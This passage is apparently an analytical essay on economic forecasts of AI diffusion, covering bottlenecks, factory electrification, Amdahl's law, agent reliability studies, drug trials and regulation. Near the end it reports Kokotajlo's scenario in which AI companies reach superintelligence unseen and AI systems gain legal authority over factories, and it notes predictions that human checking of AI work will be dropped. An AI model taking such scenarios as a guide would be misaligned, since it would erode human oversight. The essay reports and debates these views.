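Patel put Cowen's cost-disease argument to Erdil and Besiroglu, who accepted the basic argument but complained that economists never put numbers on it. To rule out explosive growth, Erdil said, someone would have to name the sectors that AI cannot improve, give their share of the economy, and say how badly a shortage there would limit everything else. This is a little unfair to Cowen, who had named government, healthcare and education and put them at about half of the economy, though he had not said how badly a shortage there would limit the rest.

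Erdil added that even the worst bottleneck leaves room for growth, because people whose work AI takes over can move to the work that remains. If the two kinds of work cannot replace each other at all and AI does its share at no cost, moving everyone to the remaining work multiplies output by 1 divided by the share of work left to people.

If half the work is left for people, as in Cowen's economy, output doubles. Over 30 years that adds about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, which is more than four times Cowen's estimate but far below 30 per cent. The calculation also assumes that software engineers can become nurses and that there are enough hospitals. Shulman made a similar argument about a sector that grows from 1 per cent of the economy to 99 per cent as everything else becomes cheap. By then, he said, people would be consuming at least a hundred times as much. The formula also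 gives a hundredfold increase, but only because the sector started so small. The dispute is therefore largely about how much work would be left for people, and for how long.

Besiroglu found it funny that economists also cite the O-ring model against explosive growth. In that model, output is the product of many inputs, so doubling one input doubles output even if the others never change. This is more optimistic than the weakest-link formula, which puts a ceiling on output. Patel objected that a person working among AI systems might contribute nothing, which would reduce output to zero. Besiroglu asked why a firm would keep such a person in the process. The best answer is that the law might require it.

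Patel also asked who would consume a hundred times as much. Besiroglu replied that average world income is about $10,000 a year, and some people happily spend millions. He expects most of the growth to come from new kinds of goods, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. GDP measures new goods worst, as Cowen noted, so a growth figure like 30 per cent is hard to interpret. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity".

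Erdil had heard a related objection from economists, who ask how much better a haircut or a restaurant meal could get. He considers this special pleading, because they would not raise it against a century of growth at 3 per cent, which makes an economy 19 times larger. Growth at 30 per cent does the same in a little over 11 years. He is right that the economy's final size cannot be the problem, but the speed could be, because a century gives people several generations to change what they want and how they live.

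### Regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is the strongest objection. Erdil said it would not be unreasonable to give a 10 to 20 per cent chance that governments would coordinate well enough to prevent explosive growth, as they have with human cloning. He thinks people overestimate this risk because they are thinking of housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where looser rules would help but would not double the economy. Besiroglu added that many voters own houses and pension funds, which would rise sharply in value with explosive growth.

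Both also rely on competition between countries. Shulman's example is the United Arab Emirates, which built Dubai partly by making construction easy. He thinks that if the United States blocked the factories and power stations, and the UAE could multiply its income a hundredfold by allowing them, the UAE would allow them and other countries would follow.

This reply is weakened by the fact that Cowen's argument does not need global coordination. American hospitals and schools could take decades to change under ordinary local rules, whatever the UAE did. Erdil himself expects growth to differ mainly between jurisdictions. A boom in the Gulf would show that explosive growth was possible, but the rest of the world would still take a long time to adopt AI.

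### Why the Industrial Revolution is their model

Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Steam engines provided far more power, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also had to change. Erdil gave the example of the light bulb. Edison tried many filaments to find one that worked well, and then had to build power stations and run cables to houses, because American homes had no electricity in about 1880.

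This is why they doubt that AI could suddenly improve itself by research alone. Progress requires chips, experiments and data as well as better ideas. They don't doubt fast growth, because in their loop all the inputs increase together. Patel suggested that AI might skip the ordinary economy and build its own robot factories in the desert. Erdil found that more plausible than a takeoff in software alone, but thought it would be much less efficient than using existing suppliers and customers. Wide use would also produce the data from which AI systems learn new skills.

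So Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends on adoption more than the arguments of most people who expect a transformation. They expect the loop to run through the ordinary economy, where Cowen expects the delays. If AI companies could do everything themselves, slow change in hospitals and law firms would hardly matter.

The Industrial Revolution is an awkward analogy for them to use here. It took generations, largely because so many things had to change together, and Erdil called it "very slow" when Besiroglu brought it up. They would answer that people had to make those changes, whereas AI workers could make them next time. But this assumes the AI workers would be free to make them.

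### Managers and nannies

Shulman says he has met several capable economists who rejected explosive growth and turned out to be imagining AI that could not do many jobs. They would say, for instance, that a firm with unlimited research would still need marketing and management. He replies that people learn to do those jobs, so AI that can learn any human job would do them too. He is right about what such AI would do, but this does not show when it will exist.

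Wiblin asked why, in that case, computers had not already raised growth. Shulman answered that they could do only a few of the economy's tasks, and that doing vastly more arithmetic is not worth much if the other tasks don't increase too. Historically, when the world doubled its computing power, the computer industry's revenue rose by only about a fifth of a doubling. He expects that fraction to approach one as computers become able to do the rest of people's work.

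Some economists expect customers to insist on human service. Shulman replied that a robot nanny with mature technology would be available day and night, and would be wittier and better informed than any person. Parents who still wanted a human would have to pay someone who was also rich and had better things to do. He pointed out that billionaires do not spend their fortunes paying other billionaires to wait on them. His argument works for nannies and waiters, but less well for judges or elected officials, whom people may want to be human for reasons other than the quality of the service.

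Wiblin also suggested that companies would be reluctant to hand authority to AI. Shulman thinks management is one of the first places they would use it, because managers are expensive and good decisions are so valuable. If the law required a human signature, executives could sign whatever their AI advisers gave them. Wiblin then made perhaps the best argument for rapid adoption. Human managers are the bottleneck now because they have to work out how to use AI, but once AI can manage, a firm can leave that problem to it. Adoption might then speed up quite abruptly, in which case today's pace would be a poor guide to later adoption.

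But someone still has to decide to hand over control. Shareholders and competitors can force a company to do it, but a public hospital or state university has no shareholders and often few competitors. Cowen's slow half of the economy consists largely of such institutions.

### "Extraordinarily fast"

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data, discussed the years to 2040 in another Epoch AI episode, recorded in 2025. Edelman said that AI was diffusing "extraordinarily fast" and that the roadblocks people expected had not appeared. She cited ChatGPT, which a large share of Americans were using within about three years of its release. New capabilities reach those users through an app they already have, and she suggested that ChatGPT could look through people's past requests and notify them when it became able to do something it had failed at before.

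Sevilla replied that firms would still want experienced engineers to check the code. Edelman expected that once the AI wrote better code than the engineers, the checking would become a formality and cheaper competitors would drop it.

Edelman may be right about software, but the roadblocks Cowen predicts are in hospitals, schools and government offices, and the number of ChatGPT users does not show whether they exist. She also expects high unemployment and "very large societal reactions", with AI dominating elections by 2035 and probably by 2030. Yet she said their central forecast leaves out politics. It describes what would happen if nobody intervened, and she is confident that people will intervene.

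Sevilla said that only about 30 per cent of Americans' working time goes on tasks that people can do entirely remotely. He therefore expects AI that can do all cognitive work, which he forecasts for about 2034, to bring growth of about 10 per cent a year. He thinks growth of 30 per cent a year would require robots. Under the worst-case formula, automating 30 per cent of work raises output by 43 per cent, or 3.6 per cent a year if it takes a decade. The rest of the 10 per cent annual growth he expects would have to come from faster research and from AI making physical work more productive.

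Robots are slow to build, and at $100,000 each, $100 billion buys only a million of them. Edelman thought early robots could help build later ones, so going from the first 10,000 to 100 million might take as little as three years. Sevilla compared the task to building up the car industry, but said the industry makes about 100,000 cars a year. It actually makes tens of millions, which makes Edelman's estimate more plausible.

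Edelman also said she would not be very surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. Less than two years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sevilla had expected AI to do most of the work on some famous problem by 2030, with mathematicians pointing it in the right direction. The proof supports their optimism about capabilities but is little evidence about diffusion, because a proof does not depend on adoption by institutions such as hospitals. Erdil had told Barnett that automating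 mathematics alone would do little for growth, since science has "hundreds of bottlenecks".

### Late AI and fast growth

When AGI will arrive and how quickly the economy will adopt it are separate questions, and the people in this dispute hold almost every combination of views on them.

| | AI able to do the work | Growth after that |
|---|---|---|
| Cowen | No date, but expert-level answers in economics by about 2027 | About half a point above trend |
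| Sevilla | About 2034 | About 10 per cent a year until there are enough robots |
| Barnett | 2035 to 2040 | Probably 30 per cent a year or more |
| Besiroglu | About 2040 | 30 per cent a year or more |
| Erdil | About 2045 | 30 per cent a year or more |

In this small group, the people who expect AI later also expect more growth from it, partly because members of the group mean different things by "AI". Erdil's date is for a system that can do all of a remote job. He points out that a travel agent spends only a small part of the day booking flights, and the system would have to do the rest too. It would therefore fit into a firm with little reorganisation. Cowen has in mind a system that answers questions brilliantly, which would arrive sooner but leave the firm with more to do. Erdil's date therefore already includes some of what Cowen counts as adoption lag.

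Erdil's own lag is hard to pin down. He told Barnett that AI able to do any remote job was perhaps 30 years away and that he expected sustained growth above 5 per cent in about 35, which implies a lag of roughly five years. On Patel's podcast three weeks later, he gave 2045 as his date for AGI, which would make the lag about 15 years if his growth forecast were unchanged. He also estimated that the American economy would be about 5 per cent smaller in 2030 without AI, so AI would add up to one percentage point a year. That is about twice Cowen's figure, and Erdil expects it 15 years before AGI.

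## Why firms take years to reorganise around a new technology

Erdil and Besiroglu's growth loop assumes that AI workers could rebuild firms and factories about as fast as they could staff them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the rebuilding is the slow part. They base this on American factories' switch from steam to electricity, and they expect software companies to go through something similar. The fullest account of this argument is AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote that Narayanan gave to machine-learning researchers in Seoul that July.

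The keynote's main example of the four stages is software engineering, because programmers have adopted AI unusually quickly. The factories went through equivalent stages.

| Stage | Software | Factories |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Models get better at writing code | Engineers learn to generate and transmit electricity |
| Products | Coding agents | Reliable motors, from about 1885 |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to supervise agents | Owners put a motor where the steam engine stood |
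| Adaptation | Firms rethink who makes software, and for whom | Owners redesign the factory around many small motors |

Programmers began with "vibe coding", in which they described what they wanted and accepted whatever the model wrote. They found this a poor way to make software that customers rely on, and have since developed stricter methods. But Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software.

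A year earlier, on Bankless, he had sketched what this might look like. Companies now write a program once and sell it to hundreds of customers, who have to fit their work to it. If code were cheap enough, an engineer could make a program for a single firm, team or user, and would spend most of the day finding out what the client wanted. In the keynote he wondered whether software companies would still exist, since other firms might write their own software. He called this speculation, though at least one anecdote supports it. A 50-person consulting firm hired its first full-stack software developer in January 2026 and a second in April, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026) by the person who runs it. The same commentary reports that AI now generates 75 per cent of Google's new code, but a company could reach that figure without changing what its teams do or what it sells.

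Narayanan also went further in Seoul than he had on Bankless: he now agrees, in one sense, with people who say that AGI already exists. He thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved, because the remaining barriers are in firms, professions and laws. He said the economic potential is "not gated by capability". He allows that recursive self-improvement might break the pattern, but he does not expect it to put people out of work suddenly.

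### The electric factory

A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, and the owner had to arrange everything else around it. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

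Manufacturers probably began to drive machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Edison started selling power. At first most of them only replaced the engine with a motor. In 1895 a Columbia professor, F. B. Crocker, visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, where one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts.

Narayanan says this kind of drop-in replacement "did not work", and warns against expecting AI agents to be drop-in replacements for workers. "Did not work" is a little too strong. The motors worked, and a Maine shoe factory still ran this way in 1962, but the owners gained little. In the 1890s some owners went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of the product, so even the largest of these savings lowered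 the total cost by about 0.75 per cent.

The large gains came from putting a motor on every machine. This usually cost somewhat more to install, and a factory might need five to seven times as much motor capacity. But it let owners take down the shafts and place machines in the order in which the work passed between them. Cranes could travel overhead, and buildings could be lighter because the roof no longer had to hold up tons of moving metal. Owners could also spread the work over a single storey. In 1901 Crocker reported that, according to manufacturers, output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed the motors even if they had used several times as much power.

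The change was still slow. Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and 78 per cent in 1929. These figures fit the logistic curve described earlier with k at about 0.14, almost exactly the slow speed in that example. At this rate a technology takes 31 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual users.

### What the forty years consisted of

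Narayanan told his audience that the redesigned factory took 40 years to develop. The comparison with electricity goes back to the economic historian Paul David. In the late 1980s economists could not understand why firms were spending so much on computers while productivity barely grew. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), David answered that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity. According to Faster, Please!, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting two decades after the light bulb was invented. The productivity gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station.

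The productivity gain was large when it came. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that for some three decades the output American manufacturers got from a given amount of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 per cent a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

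The history supports Narayanan's main point that the technology produced gains only after firms had reorganised. It does not support his explanation of the delay, which is that it took 40 years to recognise that electricity was a very different technology. Engineers recognised this quite early. One was recommending separate motors for separate groups of machines in 1891. By 1901 Crocker had his reports of 20 or 30 per cent more output, and by 1904 most observers expected nearly all large machine tools to have their own motors eventually. The idea was at least 15 years old before it did much for national productivity.

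In David's explanation, factory owners would have lost money by scrapping steam and water-powered plants that still worked. The new designs appeared first in growing industries that needed new buildings anyway, such as tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment. Elsewhere, owners waited for the old buildings to wear out. Architects and electrical engineers had to learn the new methods one site at a time. Power from the utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–17, partly because the utilities had by then largely escaped regulation by individual towns.

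The labour market also changed in those years, for reasons that had little to do with electricity. More than a million Europeans a year had been emigrating to the United States before 1914. The war stopped most of them, and Congress then severely restricted immigration. By the early 1920s industrial workers' hourly pay was 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think the productivity surge came from the combination of electrification and these changes in the labour market. In his 1990 paper David had found that the spread of motors inside factories could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

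Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, tested this account in Britain, Japan and Germany as well as the United States. Labour productivity in manufacturing accelerated in every country except Germany, and the acceleration was correlated with the spread of electricity. They also found that, after allowing for booms and slumps, the American trend had begun to rise in about 1906. That is roughly 25 years after the first power station, so the gains arrived earlier and more gradually than the 40-year figure suggests.

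### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more specific account of where the time goes in software. They start from an observation many programmers have made since they began using agents, that writing code was not what held them up. Willison (2026) quotes the question that follows: if it isn't the code, what is it? Surveys of how developers spend their time point to things like meetings, but that leaves open what developers do in the meetings.

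Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide software engineering into a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding means finding out what customers need, writing a specification and planning. Executing means writing and debugging the code. Delivering means testing the product, maintaining it and fitting it into the customer's systems, and it requires someone who understands the code well enough to take responsibility for it. AI shrinks the middle layer. They write that better models alone will not be enough to overcome the other two layers' resistance to automation.

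In the keynote Narayanan put executing at "maybe one-third" of the work. How much that limits the gain follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for a similar problem in computing. If p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets, then

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at one third and coding ten times faster, the speed-up is 1/(0.667 + 0.033), or 1.43. If coding took no time at all, p/s would be zero and the speed-up would be 1/0.667, or 1.5. A project that used to take 30 days would take 21 days in the first case and 20 in the second. So once agents can code ten times faster than people, any further increase in their speed saves the firm at most one more day on that project. This is the same limit as in Erdil's worst case for the whole economy.

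The gain could also be smaller. Narayanan says the outer layers are arguably growing as the middle one shrinks, since someone has to specify and check all the extra code. If deciding and delivering took 50% longer, they would use up the original 30 days and there would be no speed-up. He gives a similar example from law, where AI has made lawsuits much easier to file and each new lawsuit creates more work for lawyers.

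But Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same. A team that can produce a working program in an hour might build three versions and let the customer choose, instead of spending two weeks on a specification. Coding would replace some of the work of deciding what to build. The law also measures only how quickly a firm finishes a project, so it doesn't count extra output, such as more lawsuits or more code, whether or not that output benefits anyone.

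### Whether one third is the right share

The limit depends heavily on how much of the work agents can do.

| Share of the work agents can do | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 |
| Half | 2 |
| Two thirds | 3 |
| 90 per cent | 10 |

Narayanan's own argument gives a reason to expect agents' share of the work to rise. He thinks AI is much better at tasks whose results someone can verify, and expects it to keep improving at them. Testing, which he places in the delivery layer, is among the easiest work to verify. Agents can also draft specifications from a customer's complaints and emails. If deciding, executing and delivering each take a third of the time, and agents do all the coding and half of the deciding and delivering, people are left with a third of the work. The maximum speedup is then 3 instead of 1.5.

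A more basic problem with the one-third figure is that it describes software firms as they are now. Many of a firm's meetings happen because the person who knows the customer is not the person who writes the code. An engineer who talks to the customer and then directs several agents needs fewer meetings. Reorganising the firm in this way is what Narayanan means by adaptation, and it would shrink the layers that he says resist compression. The 1.5 limit therefore applies to firms that buy agents and otherwise stay the same, like the Taftville mill, which installed a new motor but kept its old shafts.

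Most of what remains after that is accountability. Narayanan compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls the crane but does none of the lifting. Edelman, by contrast, expected competition to eliminate the checking. Narayanan might accept that this could happen, because he is partly recommending that people keep these layers, not just predicting that they will. He calls a future in which AI systems own and run companies "already dystopian", even if the systems have good aims, and he wants policy to prevent it. That position is respectable, but it makes the slow timetable depend on people choosing it.

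One of the keynote's claims about capability already looks dated. Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which scientists find surprising connections, and that any counterexamples were few and mostly in narrow areas such as the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. Four months later Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is not a narrow problem. The proof was found with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Narayanan's distinction between verifiable and unverifiable work holds up better. A computer can check a proof line by line, but it can't check in the same way whether a hospital has ordered the right software.

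### Reliability

Narayanan also suggested in the keynote that organisations that get little out of AI may know something about its limits that the AI industry doesn't. Reliability is the concern people cite most often. Benchmarks usually report only how often an agent succeeds, and a 70 per cent success rate can describe two different kinds of agent. One always succeeds on 70 per cent of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so a firm can give it the tasks it is good at. The other has a 30 per cent chance of failing any task, so a firm can hardly let it deal with customers unsupervised.

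In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tried to measure the difference. They ran two sets of tasks on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the agent has to issue refunds or change bookings. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

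They ran every task five times under the same conditions. They then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the data format, and gave the agent's tools a 20 per cent chance of failing. Each agent also rated its confidence after finishing. From the results they calculated 12 measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time can still do terrible damage in the remaining 1 per cent.

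Narayanan said in Seoul that over those 24 months accuracy shot up while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The paper reports moderate reliability gains on the customer service tasks and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They coped well when a tool broke, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models were noticeably better at judging how often they were right overall, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

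These results are useful, but it is easy to read too much into the overall score. The researchers designed it to be independent of accuracy, and this has an odd effect on one of its parts. They measure the consistency of outcomes on a task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, the same as one that always succeeds. The 70 per cent agent that might fail at anything scores 0.16. Now imagine an agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on every task, and a successor that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Both score 0.36, so by this measure there has been no progress. But the chance of succeeding five times in a row has gone from 0.03 per cent to 33 per cent. A firm deciding what to hand over would notice that. Only some of the 12 measures work this way, but a nearly flat reliability score is compatible with a large increase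 in the number of tasks an agent can do dependably.

The study covers two benchmarks with one software set-up for each, and it includes only 26 customer-service tasks. The newest models it tested are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The companies behind all three have since released more capable models, so the plateau it describes is the one seen in mid-2026.

The findings help to explain which uses have spread. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a programmer reviews a coding assistant's work before it takes effect, so the assistant can be useful without being reliable. An unattended agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time but fails unpredictably may be unacceptable. Narayanan similarly says that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and working without supervision.

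But this is awkward for his larger argument. If firms keep a person in charge because agents are unreliable, then the agents' shortcomings are holding adoption back, as Patel believes. In the keynote, Narayanan lists reliability among the barriers that no laboratory or new model will remove. His own study suggests otherwise. Calibration and safety improved noticeably from one generation of models to the next, and the authors take this as a sign that the companies had trained for them. Consistency may follow if the companies train for that too. If it does, firms could hand over much more work without being redesigned, so the potential does partly depend on capability.

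### Whether an agent could reorganise the firm

The obvious objection to comparing AI with electric motors is that an AI agent might help to redesign a firm, which a motor could not do for a factory. Wiblin made a version of this objection to Shulman when he suggested that a firm could leave an AI manager to work out how to use AI.

How much time this would save depends on what causes the delay. Good designs were available early in the factories' 40-year transition, and a manufacturer with a sound ten-year-old steam plant would have been right to keep it, even if a clever adviser had recommended replacing it. Such an adviser could have removed most of the delay if the factories had spent those years working out what to do, as Narayanan implies. Intelligence would have helped most with the shortage of architects and engineers who knew the new methods. AI has an advantage here, since a company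 can run as many copies of a competent agent as it can pay for, whereas each engineer had to learn the trade separately.

The other causes of the delay apply less to software and office work. A law firm has no steam engine to write off, and it can rent AI over its existing internet connection. This is a reason to expect AI to spread faster than electric motors did, perhaps much faster. But when David compared computers with dynamos in 1990, he saw a difficulty. A firm's records, procedures and reporting lines do not wear out as old factories do, so it may never have to replace them. One reader of AI as Normal Technology who works with large companies commented that automating a single task often exposes broken handoffs and unclear responsibilities elsewhere. An agent could find these faults quickly, but fixing them usually means taking work or authority away from somebody who may have a say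 in the decision.

On Bankless, Kokotajlo pointed out that the United States converted car plants to aircraft production during the Second World War far faster than ordinary businesses reorganise. In his scenario, fear of losing to China leads the president to cut regulations and work with the AI companies in much the same way. He also argues that the best managers already build things several times faster than typical ones, citing SpaceX and Boeing. Superintelligent managers might be three to five times faster again, so a wartime conversion might take a third to a fifth as long as it did in the 1940s. He therefore estimates that reorganisation would take about a year rather than decades.

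The wartime case is good evidence that reorganisation has no fixed speed. The 1920s also support this, since factory owners moved faster once labour had become expensive and power cheap. But in the war the government was the customer, and it wanted a product that engineers already knew how to make. Most factories had also switched to electric motors by then, which made machines easier to move. A firm adopting AI in peacetime has to discover what its new product is and persuade customers to want it. Kokotajlo's estimate also depends on the race with China frightening governments enough to make them behave as they did in wartime.

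New firms can avoid most of this. The first industries to electrify were those putting up new buildings, and a start-up can likewise organise around agents from its first day, without committees or old procedures to fight over. Software is an easy business to enter, so established companies there may not have decades to adapt before others take their customers. But opening a hospital, a bank or a school takes a licence, and regulators decide how much of the work a human must do.

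## Regulation, clinical trials and public opposition

Guests who expect AI to spread slowly often blame regulation, but they use the word for three different delays. The first is permission, because a company may not sell a drug or write a prescription until an official or a licensed professional allows it. The second is testing, which takes time because somebody has to try the product on people and wait for the results. The third is political opposition, which can block a change or reverse one that has already happened.

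AI affects the delays from regulation, clinical trials and public opposition differently. A willing government can grant permission in a day. But if a side effect takes two years to appear, neither a government nor a superintelligence can observe it in two months. Public opposition may even increase as AI improves. So anyone who forecasts a 30-year lag because of regulation needs to explain which delay they mean.

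### A drug that takes ten years instead of twenty

Cowen gave Patel the example of a drug that would once have taken 20 years and now takes ten. AI speeds up the early work, but "our system of clinical trials and regulation" still comes at the end. Narayanan also said in his Seoul keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, that trials are the hard part of developing a treatment and often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. He doesn't expect self-improving AI to cure cancer automatically, because computation inside a laboratory can't remove that bottleneck.

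Suppose a drug takes 20 years, half of it for discovery and half for trials and approval.

| | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Discovery twice as fast | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 1 year | 10 years | 11 years |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 10 years | 10 years |

Cowen's forecast of ten years matches the bottom row of the table. With this split between discovery and trials, the forecast already assumes that AI makes discovery instant. If trials instead take 15 of the 20 years, instant discovery saves only five.

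A delay does not by itself limit how many drugs reach patients. If AI discovered 100 good drugs in 2027 and companies tested them side by side, all 100 could arrive in 2037, after ten years in which patients noticed little. But the trials would need volunteers. At 5,000 people per drug, 100 drugs would require half a million volunteers and 10,000 drugs would require 50 million. AI could reduce the number of volunteers by picking better candidates, since most drugs that enter human trials fail.

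Amodei gave Patel two vaccine examples, the first of which was COVID-19. He said it took a year and a half to get the vaccine out to everyone. Discovery was a tiny part of that. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. So the scenario in the bottom row of the table has more or less happened already, without much help from AI, and the steps after discovery took 11 months instead of ten years.

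Part of that speed came from governments, which paid for factories before the trials had finished. The rest came from the disease itself. A vaccine trial cannot finish until enough people who received the placebo fall ill. If a trial needs 150 cases and gives 15,000 people a placebo, it takes three months when 4 per cent of them catch the disease each year, but five years when 0.2 per cent do. COVID spread quickly and made people ill within days. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would have neither advantage, and an emergency decree would not speed it up much.

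Amodei's second example was polio. He said the vaccine had existed for 50 years (it is closer to 70) and that the Gates Foundation and others were still trying to eradicate the disease in remote places. The vaccine works and governments want it, so the delay comes from health workers having to reach every child, sometimes in a war zone, rather than from approval or testing. Polio therefore belongs with Cowen's example of clean water. Amodei called polio the most difficult case and does not expect most of the economy to be like it.

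### Amodei on whether regulation will destroy the benefits

Patel dismisses most talk of diffusion, but he took this part of the objection seriously. He told Amodei about a bill introduced in Tennessee in December 2025 that would make it an offence to knowingly train an AI to provide emotional support. He feared that a patchwork of such laws would remove AI's benefits one at a time without addressing the dangers that worry Amodei. He asked why Anthropic had opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

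Amodei called the Tennessee bill "dumb" but opposed the moratorium, which would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years with no federal plan to replace their laws. He thought that was crazy given the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism. He would accept a single federal standard that overrode state laws, starting with transparency rules. He was not very worried about a patchwork of state laws, since the great majority of state bills never pass and officials often interpret foolish laws leniently.

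He worried more about drug approval, because he expects AI to discover drugs so quickly that the "pipeline will get jammed up". This differs from Cowen's fixed ten years because the queue would keep growing. If regulators can review 50 drugs a year and 500 arrive each year, 4,500 will be waiting after a decade, which is 90 years' work. In practice, regulators would review the most promising drugs first. Even if they never reviewed more than 50 a year, patients would get the best 50 of each 500, which would probably be much better than the 50 they get now.

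Amodei proposes loosening the rules, which he said were designed for "drugs that barely work" and often have serious side effects. He expects many AI-discovered drugs to be obviously safe and effective. Statistics support him on efficacy, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients.

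Showing that a drug is safe is harder than showing that it works. To be 95 per cent confident that a side effect occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000, a trial must treat about 3,000 people with no cases (0.999^3,000 = 0.05), however effective the drug is. If the harm takes five years to develop, the trial must last five years. An AI might learn to predict such harms, but regulators would want to see a record of correct predictions before relying on it, and compiling that record requires trials.

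When Patel suggested that AI's benefits were fragile, Amodei mostly disagreed. He said that in rich countries "markets function pretty well" and regulators find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and makes a lot of money. He cited his failure to get stricter controls on chip exports to China. He said almost everyone in Congress agreed with the case for them, but the sales continued because of the money involved.

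The chip example is weaker than he suggests. Chip companies got what they wanted as long as Congress did nothing, but a drug company needs a regulator to act. An industry rich enough to block a new rule may still be unable to remove an old one. Hospitals, schools and law firms work under old rules, and Cowen's slow half of the economy includes many organisations like them.

Amodei worried more about people in poor countries, where markets work badly, and about someone in rural Mississippi who might not get a cure that exists. He thinks they will have to depend on philanthropy because the market will not reach them on its own.

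### Opposition that grows with AI

When Patel asked Cowen which bottlenecks he had in mind, Cowen answered "Humans". He expected much more opposition once AI "starts changing what the world looks like". He thought it would come mainly from parents who can see the benefits but have raised their children for a different world and do not want the one AI would bring, rather than from people who think AI will kill everyone. He predicted a massive fight and said he had no idea how it would go.

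Patel and Kokotajlo, who disagree with Cowen, expect better AI to shorten the adoption lag. If Cowen is right, better AI also lengthens the lag, because it disrupts more lives. Adoption would then slow as it spread, and the middle of the S-curve would be less steep than the early figures suggest. A lack of public opposition today would be weak evidence of how people will react when AI takes over their work.

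But Cowen predicted only that there would be a fight. His 30-year lag depends on opponents winning often, and he gave no reason to think they would. It is also harder to organise against less visible uses of AI, such as an accountant using it to do twice as many tax returns, than to vote against a data centre or a robot taxi.

Narayanan expects a backlash too, but he thinks it depends more on how the AI industry behaves. He told the researchers in Seoul that if they accepted that AI would do much of their work and set no clear boundaries, they would provoke a stronger political backlash than the present one.

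### Rivalry with China

Kokotajlo's reply is that governments will remove the obstacles themselves. In the Bankless debate he accepted that regulations and cautious customers would slow AI down, but much less than Narayanan thinks, because the United States and China each fear losing to the other. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies automate their own research and end up with superintelligence before the public has seen it.
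2. They tell the president that China is building the same thing and will use it to transform its economy and its armed forces.
3. The president agrees to cut regulations and sets up special economic zones, where the usual rules don't apply.
4. Superintelligent systems get legal authority and money to run factories in those zones.

He again cited the wartime conversion of American factories as a precedent, which is also the basis for his one-year estimate. He stressed that he was predicting this, not recommending it. His greatest worry about *AI 2027* is that it might help cause the race it describes, but he thinks the companies will make the China argument whether or not he writes about it.

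Narayanan replied that a mobilisation on that scale would be a choice. It would mean suspending civil liberties and, "in a very real sense", democracy, and he saw no reason to do it unless each side assumed the other would. He pointed to surveys in which Americans are more apprehensive than excited about AI, and thought the public could defeat an alliance between the government and the big technology companies. He added that schools, banks and hospitals decide how much authority to give AI, and can refuse to give it any, regardless of what the companies want.

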